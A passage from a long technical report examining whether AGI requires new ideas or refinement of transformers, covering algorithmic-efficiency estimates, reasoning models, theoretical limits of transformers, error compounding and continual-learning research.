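| Epoch AI | about 10 times | 2 to 50 | A best guess for all training |

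The range for the 2024 study is a later one based on updated data, and Scher's range applies to his overall estimate of 20 times a year.

Much of the difference between 3 and 60 comes from what the researchers counted. Catching up is easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, and the compute used to create the stronger model isn't counted. Scher also included reasoning models at their highest settings, which need less training compute partly because they use more at inference. In one of his examples, a Qwen3 model outperformed a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth as much training compute. The Qwen3 model took more compute to run because it wrote far more tokens per answer.

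The lower estimates are also uncertain. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the study's estimate much too high or too low, and an Epoch AI newsletter post by one of the study's lead authors calls the objection potentially devastating. However, a separate measure is close to the original figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

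Even if we knew exactly how fast efficiency has improved, we would not know how many new ideas were involved. Efficiency could triple every year because researchers keep making discoveries, because they keep cleaning their data, or because one old discovery yields larger gains as models grow.

### One large idea and many small ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablation experiments, in which they changed one part of a small transformer back to an older version and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. The parts included the methods for encoding word order, keeping the network's numbers in a workable range, and adjusting its parameters. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

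Combining the changes also improved efficiency less than the separate results suggested. Multiplying the individual gains, including the step from an LSTM to a transformer, predicted a factor of 21.7, but the combined system was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens bring the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

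Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters, the transformers' error fell faster as compute grew. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy error target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^(−a) for the LSTM and as C^(−b) for the transformer, where C is compute and b is larger than a, the transformer's compute advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). For example, if a were three quarters of b, 10,000 times more compute would make the advantage ten times larger.

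Extending their curves to the compute budgets of 2023, the team arrived at a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM:

- a factor of 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- a factor of 3.7 from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data
- a factor of about 2.6 from everything else they included

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of this. The 2024 study attributed to it only a sevenfold gain, or about 20% of the total, but assumed that the transformer reduces error by the same proportion at every scale.

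Gundlach's team also built a "retro" transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. As compute increased, its error fell at nearly the same rate as a modern transformer's. So these improvements reduced the compute needed to reach a given error by a roughly constant factor, whereas the move away from the LSTM changed how much each further increase in compute reduced error.

This makes the yearly rates in the table harder to interpret, because a steady rise in measured efficiency is poor evidence of a steady flow of new ideas. The efficiency of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, even if nobody invents anything, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. The same models show no growth when measured against an ordinary transformer, since their advantage over it stays at twofold.

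The factor of 352 deserves some suspicion because it depends on extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude in compute, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls heroic. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well but have never put the same effort into large LSTMs, so some of the gap may come from tuning. When the team changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the transformer and Chinchilla's correction still made up most of the gain.

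### The part played by data

The ablation experiments held the data fixed, but some researchers think most of the improvement came from data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points to the shift from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At their largest training budget, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

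The improvements in data came mostly from extracting and filtering web text more carefully, which is refinement. But Patel and Han think the result may not hold for large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They also warn against dismissing the work on models. Much of it aimed to keep training from breaking down or running out of memory at large scale, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit.

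Filtering can also do only so much with a limited supply of human text, so refinement may not continue despite its long record.

### What the accounting implies for each side

The best evidence for the execution view is how little the ideas after the transformer contributed. In Gundlach's accounting, the largest of these gains came from Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and training data. That gain was a factor of 3.7, which is less than the compute used to train notable models grows in a single year. If the years from 2017 to 2023 are a guide, a field can advance a long way with one architecture, better data and larger computers.

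Someone who expects AGI to need a breakthrough can cite the same numbers. By 2023, the transformer was improving models as much as a little over four years of growth in compute would, and this benefit was still rising. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend more on finding new architectures than on refining old ones. This goes beyond their evidence, which measures how much compute the transformer saved. Over the same period, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than algorithms did, accounting for 60 to 95% of it in one of the 2024 study's calculations.

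Efficiency factors are also poorly suited to measuring the kind of idea the dispute is about. An efficiency factor measures how much more compute an old method would need to match a new one, which assumes that the old method could get there eventually. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that the choice of target matters a great deal for this reason. If the target is easy, early models can reach it with more compute, so algorithms look unimportant. But an early model might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard target, and then algorithms appear to explain nearly everything. A breakthrough in the strict sense would have an infinite efficiency factor, and no curve fitted to easier targets would predict it.

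A necessary idea may also be already known but look useless. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas may look bad at small scale but good at large scale, and only a developer with a lot of compute could discover their value. People who think AGI is a matter of execution could call that scaling up a known technique, while those who think it requires new ideas could call it finding the missing breakthrough.

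### Reasoning models as a test case

Gundlach's accounting stops in 2023, before the most important recent change in how developers train language models. Getting models to write out intermediate steps began as a prompting technique that required no change to the models themselves. In 2022 researchers at Google found that large models solved more arithmetic word problems if the prompt contained examples with the working shown. Another group found that just adding "Let's think step by step" often helped.

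OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was different because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning steps. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it built a similar model, R1. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could also use tools while reasoning. Developers have since extended this kind of training to longer tasks, such as writing software over many steps, and by 2026 it was a normal part of building a leading model.

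The first reasoning models brought large gains. Epoch AI estimates that, on tests of science questions and competition mathematics, they improved results roughly as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have. On the ability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4o scored 1.77 and GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, scored 2.09. The first full o1 scored 2.28, and even the smaller o1-mini scored 2.16. From October 2024 to the end of the study, every model that set a new record on the scale was a reasoning model.

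Reasoning may not explain all of the faster progress in those years. The study estimated that the rate of improvement roughly doubled in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The method for detecting such changes is also unreliable. In simulations with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

The argument for calling reasoning a new method is that the model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating text, so it can find approaches that were never in its training data. Ho and his co-authors call the rise of reasoning models a paradigm shift.

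However, almost every ingredient was old. Reinforcement learning is decades older than language models, and OpenAI had already used it to make chatbots more helpful. People were already prompting models to answer step by step, and the network was still a transformer that produced one token at a time. Cheng found that a change in how often a model uses its existing strategies could explain many of the results, which also fits this interpretation.

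Millidge argues that the combination worked when it did because pre-training had made models good enough to succeed fairly often. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. If a model solves one problem in 100,000, nearly all the computation produces nothing useful, but if it solves one in ten, every batch of attempts contains something to reinforce. Epoch AI similarly argues that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time for GPT-2.

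Reasoning was nevertheless a new method under the definition used here, because training a language model on the outcomes of its own chains of thought was a new training principle. A developer who had only enlarged models and cleaned their data would not have arrived at it. Whether it was also a breakthrough depends on whether AGI could have been reached without it, which nobody has tested. GPT-4.5's score suggests that reaching AGI without reasoning would at least have been much more expensive.

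The case shows that a new method can build on existing work. Established laboratories developed this one from known parts, without replacing the transformer. If learning on the job turns out to need a new method, it could be developed in much the same way.

### Are current models still transformers?

DeepSeek-V3, whose design is published, came out almost six years after GPT-2, but Epoch AI remarks that the two don't look very different as algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and newer forms of attention and of encoding word order. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and Epoch AI doubts that differences like these could account for such a large gain.

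The larger changes since then have been attempts to make attention cheaper on long texts.

- Compressed attention stores a shorter version of each token's key and value, which saves memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses this.
- Sparse attention lets a token draw on a selection of the earlier tokens. In DeepSeek's version, a small and cheap component first scores the earlier tokens, and full attention then applies only to those with the highest scores. The Chinese company Z.ai adopted this for GLM-5, a mixture of experts that it released in February 2026.
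- Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a summary of fixed size, which the layer updates at each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, also from February 2026, uses it in three of every four layers and keeps ordinary attention in the fourth.
- State-space layers, such as Mamba, also carry a fixed-size summary forward but update it by a different rule. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine many of these layers with a few attention layers.

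Mixtures of experts, compressed attention and sparse attention are clearly refinements, since they reduce the memory or computation a transformer needs. Linear attention and state-space layers are closer to the border between a refinement and a new idea. They carry a summary forward from token to token, which makes them recurrent like the LSTM, so they bring back part of what the transformer replaced. Unlike the LSTM, they allow hardware to process many tokens of a training text at once.

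These hybrids keep some layers of ordinary attention because a summary of fixed size loses information as a text gets longer, while attention can still look up an exact name or number from thousands of tokens earlier. As with Jamba, "refined transformer" is still a fair description of them, but it would become misleading if developers removed the last attention layers without making the models less capable.

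Gundlach's results suggest a less arbitrary way to distinguish new frameworks from refinements, based on whether a design changes the rate at which error falls with compute. The transformer changed that rate when it replaced the LSTM, but the refinements removed from the retro transformer did not. By this test, a hybrid that reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale would be a refinement. One whose advantage kept widening with scale would have a better claim to be a new framework, however much of the old design it kept.

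Outsiders can't directly check any of this for the leading closed models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, training data and training method from its 2023 technical report on the model, and such secrecy has since become normal among the leading American laboratories. Outsiders have had to rely on rumours even for whether GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. Cunningham and colleagues list other things that laboratories could measure and share but outsiders don't know, including how fast efficiency is improving inside the laboratories and how they divide their research spending between people, data and compute.

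A closed laboratory could therefore have moved further from the 2017 transformer design than the open models have. In February 2026, Altman bet that a better architecture was still to be found, which is some indirect evidence that OpenAI, at least, had not yet replaced the transformer.

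## Is there anything a transformer cannot do in principle?

The execution view's third premise is that transformers face no barrier in principle. Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can do when it has to answer immediately, but these limits largely disappear once the model can write down intermediate steps.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer sends the text through its layers once to produce each token. A network with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of attention whether the text has ten tokens or a million. A longer text only adds work to each round, so the network can do a huge number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number one after another.

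Complexity theorists study this kind of computation using circuits of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, and a circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Sorting and multiplication are in TC0. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that threshold circuits within these limits can simulate a single pass of any transformer. A single pass therefore cannot solve a problem outside TC0, whatever the network's parameters.

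The proof assumes that the network's precision, the number of bits in each of its numbers, grows with the logarithm of the text's length. About 20 bits are enough to write down a position in a text of a million tokens. Real transformers use a fixed number of bits, which makes them even weaker on very long inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that one pass at fixed precision cannot determine whether most of the digits in an arbitrarily long string are ones. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that the TC0 limit still holds at precision far beyond what is practical.

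### Tracking a series of swaps

Suppose five balls lie in a row and a text lists a thousand swaps, starting with balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The task is to work out where ball 5 ends up. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use this example in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* because many ordinary tasks have the same structure, such as following the pieces in a chess game or the values of variables in a program. Tracking the order of five or more objects is also as hard as any problem in a class called NC1. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that any other state-tracking task in this class can be converted into this one.

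A network could take a shortcut, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. It could combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, and then keep combining the results in pairs until one is left. A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds and a million would take 20. But nobody has found a way to do it in a fixed number of rounds however many swaps there are, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one. If they are right, every transformer has some number of swaps beyond which it cannot reliably track the balls in one pass.

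This barrier is weaker in practice than it sounds. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, so a deep network could in principle handle very long lists, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result doesn't rule out success on short inputs. The belief that TC0 and NC1 differ is also unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC0 might contain every problem solvable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

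Switching to the newer layers in today's hybrid models would not remove the limit. Merrill and colleagues proved that state-space layers such as Mamba are also confined to TC0, even though they are recurrent. In their experiments, neither transformers nor state-space models learned to track rearrangements of five objects with a fixed number of layers, whereas an older kind of recurrent network learned to do so with one layer. A state-space layer also learned the task after a small change to how it updates its summary.

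### What written steps and memory add

When a model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can continue the calculation through all its layers again. If the model writes down the order of the balls after each swap, the next pass only has to apply one more swap.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates what a transformer can compute to the number of steps it writes. The differences between the rows below depend on standard conjectures, such as TC0 ≠ NC1.

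| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at most, but not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to n | Swap tracking, and any other task for a machine with a fixed number of states |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

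In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a minimal computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape and moves one square left or right after each step. The transformer writes one token per step, recording the symbol written, the direction of the move and the machine's state. No token contains the whole tape, so the transformer must work out which symbol is on the current square before it can write the next token. It adds up the past moves to find where the machine is, uses attention to find the last time the machine was on that square, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

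This construction slightly changes how the network normalises its numbers and uses an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with fixed precision: T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. In its experiments, a small, shallow transformer could learn to combine permutations when it used written steps. Without them, small transformers needed many layers or failed completely.

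The theorems also let the text grow as long as necessary, whereas a real model has a limited context window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a deterministic model reading inputs of limited length can only be in a finite number of states, which limits what it can compute. Without changing the weights of Google's Flan-U-PaLM, he connected the model to an external memory it could read and write, and showed that the combination could run any program, given enough memory and time. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) showed that a language model can do this without a separate memory if its chain of thought can grow without limit.

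So if human thinking is a computation, a transformer with enough steps and memory could carry it out. That removes the most direct objection to the execution view's third premise, but it is weak evidence that transformers will reach AGI. A 1980s home computer could also run any program, given enough storage and time, but someone would still have to write the program. For a transformer, training would have to produce it.

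### What training finds

The network's parameters in these proofs are chosen by hand. Gradient descent might never find the same parameters, or might find others that work only on inputs like those in training.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, measured this gap. They used seven theories to predict which of 19 kinds of task a transformer could solve in a single pass, then trained small four-layer transformers on the tasks. The TC0 limit rules out only two of the tasks, both about whether a path connects two points in a network, and the transformers failed at both. They learned only eight of the 17 tasks it allows. Across all seven theories, predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy.

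One task the trained transformers failed was parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute parity, yet the transformers could not even fit their training examples. A likely reason is that changing any single digit changes the answer. Earlier theoretical work found that, for tasks like this, parameters that work are surrounded by parameters that don't, so the gradient gives little guidance towards them. However, Li and colleagues report that a single layer was enough for parity in their experiments, which suggests that success depends on how researchers set up the training.

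Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large language models with reasoning switched off. On 15 of the 17 tasks, no model met the 90% accuracy standard for inputs of size 128. The failures included finding a numbered item in a list, which a transformer can, in theory, easily do in one pass. These results are weak evidence of how the same models perform when they can reason first, but they show that theoretical power is a poor guide to what a trained model does.

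There is some theoretical evidence that training can find a good step-by-step method. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a series of rearrangements by writing down the state after each one. How well this carried over to longer problems depended on the task. If the task was like turning a dial, where exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, training on short problems was enough for much longer ones. In the rearrangement task, many different rearrangements move an item from second place to fourth, and these similar cases drew attention away from the relevant step. The learned method then worked only on problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

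Huang's team overcame this by training the model on its own worked solutions and doubling the length of the problems each round. They proved that this method eventually reaches the longest problems possible in their setting. A one-layer network handling artificial symbols is very different from a language model, but the proof shows that a failure to generalise can come from the training procedure even when the architecture is capable of more.

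### Do errors compound?

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that producing text one token at a time is unreliable by its nature. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and an answer that has gone off course never recovers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.005%. LeCun concludes that fixing the problem requires a major redesign, and he favours systems that plan with a learned model of the world.

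The formula is correct if its assumptions hold, but real errors are not independent. Most tokens in a proof or a program are easy once the main decisions are right, so the risk is concentrated in a few places. A longer answer can reduce the risk if the model uses the extra tokens to check earlier ones. The assumption that errors are permanent is also doubtful, because reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. Reinforcement learning encourages this, since a model that corrects its error still earns the reward.

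Even imperfect checking makes a correct answer much more likely. Suppose a system divides the 10,000 tokens into 100 stretches of 100, checks each stretch and rewrites any that fail. With e = 0.001, a stretch is right the first time with a probability of about 90%. If the checker accepts all correct work and misses 1% of the faulty stretches, each stretch ends up wrong with a probability of about 0.1%. The whole answer is then correct about 90% of the time, and the system has to rewrite only about a tenth of the stretches.

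The argument still applies where checking is difficult. If nobody can tell for two years whether a business decision was wrong, a system may build hundreds of later decisions on top of it. But people face this problem too, and it comes more from a lack of feedback than from producing one token at a time. Even on LeCun's assumptions, reducing e tenfold allows answers about ten times as long at the same reliability, so refinement can raise the limit the formula implies.

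### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

The experiments most often cited as signs of a hard limit come from 2023 and 2025. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. It also did worse on problems that needed longer chains of dependent steps. Dziri's team concluded that the models were matching pieces of problems seen in training instead of learning a general procedure. GPT-4 came before reasoning models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

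Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder, using a simulator to check every move. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

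On easy puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but on hard puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The number of steps alone didn't explain the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee's team suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of river-crossing puzzles in training.

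Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude. He objected that a full list of moves for the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles would not fit within the models' output limits, and that models could instead write a short program to produce the moves. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen later said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the point about the unsolvable puzzles is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests and partly supported both sides. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time.

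Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved a tower of 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each call to the language model proposed a single move from the current position, and the system chose every move by a vote among several calls. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI had released before Apple published its paper. The result shows that a transformer can take part in a very long calculation without its errors building up, provided that the surrounding software divides the work and catches mistakes. It doesn't show that the model could have worked out a plan, because Meyerson's team supplied the strategy.

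### Claims that no network can suffice

Some papers make the broader claim that neural networks cannot reach AGI at any scale. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that neural networks are static function approximators, meaning that they turn inputs into outputs in a fixed way and cannot reorganise their own structure. Bui holds that genuine understanding requires such reorganisation.

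The argument assumes that a fixed network must think in a fixed way. But a computer's processor is also fixed, and its behaviour changes with the program in its memory. Schuurmans showed that a language model with fixed weights can work in the same way. If the reorganisation Bui has in mind is a computation, a fixed network with memory could carry it out. If it isn't, the objection applies to all computer programs and gives no particular reason to abandon neural networks. Bui may still be right that a model has to change its weights to learn efficiently from experience, but that would need separate evidence, and a network whose weights change is still a neural network.

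*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi uses an idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to argue that they belong to different levels of description and that none can be reduced to another. In Fodor's view, economics can't be translated into physics, because coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's database are all money but share no physical property that makes them money. Bakshi infers that progress at one level doesn't carry over to the others, so neither continued scaling nor any single new architecture can produce AGI.

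That inference is the weak step. We may be unable to define money in physical terms, but a physical change to a bank's computer can still change how much money someone has. Similarly, "legal obligation" may have no definition in terms of network weights, but training that changes the weights still makes a model better at reasoning about obligations. Whether one kind of training improves many abilities is an empirical question, and the mixed results from reinforcement learning show that the answer varies. If Bakshi's argument worked, it would also count against the hope that the field needs only one more breakthrough. Bakshi allows that some of the requirements may prove reducible or solvable with methods already in development, and makes five predictions and states what would falsify each.

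## Which abilities are said to need a new idea?

The fourth premise of the execution view is that refinement will close the remaining gaps. People who reject this premise usually point to three abilities. Continual learning is the ability to make lasting improvements from new experience without losing old skills. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

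### Why models don't improve on the job

Developers freeze a language model's weights before they release it, so a user's corrections in one conversation don't change the weights used in the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news publication Transformer, explains that chatbots that seem to remember a user store notes in a separate database and consult them when needed.

Continuing to train the model on what happens to it, the obvious remedy, causes catastrophic forgetting. A network's knowledge is spread across its weights, so the changes that teach it something new also damage what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. The brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in groups of neurons that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

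Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known case that this gap matters. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rates them five out of ten at these jobs. His human editors also made mistakes at first, but they noticed small things about his audience and his taste, and became very good. Within a session, the models' suggestions often became useful after he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but this improvement was lost when the session ended.

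He compares the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays once and makes a mistake. The teacher then sends that student away and writes notes for the next one. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Patel's ratings are one person's opinion of mid-2025 models, and newer models would probably score higher. But his argument doesn't depend on the ratings, because a model that starts at eight out of ten and stays there may still be less useful after six months than an employee who starts at five and improves.

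Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that AI companies pay for large numbers of training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected to solve continual learning in three years would still want a product that could use Excel now. It also makes sense, as Patel accepts, to teach a common tool once and copy the skill to every user. His stronger point is that most jobs also involve skills specific to one company, or even to one week, and nobody will build a training environment for each of them.

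Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes the missing part more precisely in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He compares a model's context window, the text it can draw on at one time, to working memory, and its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel, the host, quantifies the difference using Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version has room in its weights for only about 0.07 bits per training token, but it stores about 320 kilobytes of keys and values for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much.

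People seem able to move information from one kind of memory to the other. Karpathy suggests that this happens during sleep, when the brain goes over the day and distils some of it into lasting changes. Language models have no such phase. He imagines one in which a model analyses its recent experience, writes practice material and trains on it, perhaps changing only a small set of weights specific to one user.

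Karpathy thinks such problems can be solved but will take about a decade. He expects the systems of 2035 to be much larger neural networks that still learn by gradient descent. In this report's terms, he predicts new methods but not necessarily a new framework.

### Could notes, long contexts and retraining be enough?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the field is overrating the problem of continual learning. Transformer quotes him as saying that if developers keep scaling, they will get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

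Longer context windows are the simplest version of this. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in about 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. But an agent that read and wrote half a million tokens each working day would produce over 60 million in six months, about 30 times as much. Attention over all of it would take a great deal of compute, so the agent would have to leave most of it out of its context.

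It can instead write notes, or search a record of its past work for relevant passages. This works well for facts but less well for skills that nobody can fully put into words. Even in programming, where most of the work is text, the notes can omit something important. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement the two had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reason for it.

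Frequent retraining does change the weights. Developers can continue training an existing model on new material, mixed with enough of the old to limit forgetting. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing a few recipes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. Someone also has to decide what the model should learn from a month of emails and meetings, and how to check that it has learned it.

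Patel suggested what may be the most promising refinement to Karpathy. Nobody designed language models to learn from examples in their context, but the ability emerged because it helped them predict text. If reinforcement learning covered many sessions, and the reward in later ones depended on what the model had kept from earlier ones, longer-term learning might emerge in the same way. The model might get better at writing notes, or learn when to fine-tune itself. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because a model still starts every session from the same point with an empty context. An external memory would partly address this problem. The larger difficulty is that training would need tasks lasting weeks or months, which provide very little feedback for the computation they use.

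### Updating the weights during use

Other researchers want the model to go on learning while it works. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model train on a text as it reads. The model predicts the next token, sees which token actually comes next, and takes a small step of gradient descent:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η · ∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

W_t is the weights after token t, ℓ_t is the prediction error on that token, and η is the step size. The weights now hold some of what the model has read, so it doesn't have to keep a key and a value for every earlier token.

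Updating an ordinary model this way hardly helps, because pre-training adjusts the weights to predict well as they are, not to be a good starting point for more learning. Tandon's team therefore made the updates part of training. In an inner loop, the model updates its weights as it reads a training text. An outer loop measures how well the model predicted during those updates and adjusts the starting weights W_0 to improve the result. In a test on small networks without attention, updating a normally trained network improved its predictions only slightly, but a network trained with both loops predicted nearly as well as one with full attention.

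The full-size version keeps attention, but only over the most recent 8,000 tokens. It updates its weights after every 1,000 tokens, which is faster and more stable than updating after each one. The updates change only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and only in the last quarter of the network. Each of these layers has a second, fixed layer beside it to protect what the model learned in pre-training.

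On texts of 128,000 tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention and had a slightly lower prediction error. It kept this advantage as the texts grew longer, while the recurrent designs Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. But 128,000 tokens is only about a novel and a half, and the model goes back to W_0 for each new text. If it carried its changes from one text to the next for months, it would again be at risk of forgetting, and only the fixed layers would protect against that. The experiment measured how well the model predicted text, which is very different from how well it would do a job after half a year.

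*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) continues work on the approach, starting from the observation that models often fail to use evidence already in their prompt. It also uses the prompt's own next tokens as the training signal, and seeks a method that takes less computation than full gradients through every layer that changes.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, go further in redesigning the network. They compare a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form lasting new memories. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward layers never change after training. Their model, Hope, fills the range between these extremes with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt to the current conversation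 but soon forget it, while the slow blocks change little, keep what they learn for longer, and can help a fast block recover something it has lost.

Hope also replaces attention with a memory that generates its own training targets and sets its own learning rate, so the model changes how it learns as well as what it stores. On three tests that kept adding new categories of text, Hope classified texts more accurately than the other methods tried, including putting examples in the prompt.

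The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't show whether Hope could learn new skills in a real workplace. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that the idea wasn't new and probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks a system with human-like learning would have to collect its own data from whatever it experiences and work out what problem it is facing, whereas Hope still depends on people to prepare the data. Ali Behrouz also doubts that his results are enough. The follow-up *VisionHOPE* (2026) extends the self-modifying memory to images, and much of its theory is about limiting the size of each update to keep the memory stable.

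Test-time training would count as a new method if it led to continual learning. It keeps the standard transformer, next-token prediction and gradient descent, but the model learns during use and is trained beforehand to do so, which is a different principle from the one behind today's products. Its ingredients are decades old, but so were most of those in reasoning models. Hope is closer to a new framework because it replaces attention. But its chain of fast and slow blocks can start from the weights of an existing transformer, and a developer who added only that part would be using a new method. Continual learning would be a matter of execution if better notes, longer contexts and training across sessions turned out to be enough.

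Patel thinks companies will release early, limited versions of continual learning and gradually improve them, as they did with learning from examples in a prompt. He thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years.

### How much experience does a learner need?

AI systems that match human skill have usually had far more practice than people. The table shows three examples, in which the human figures are rough estimates.

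| Skill | Person | AI system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
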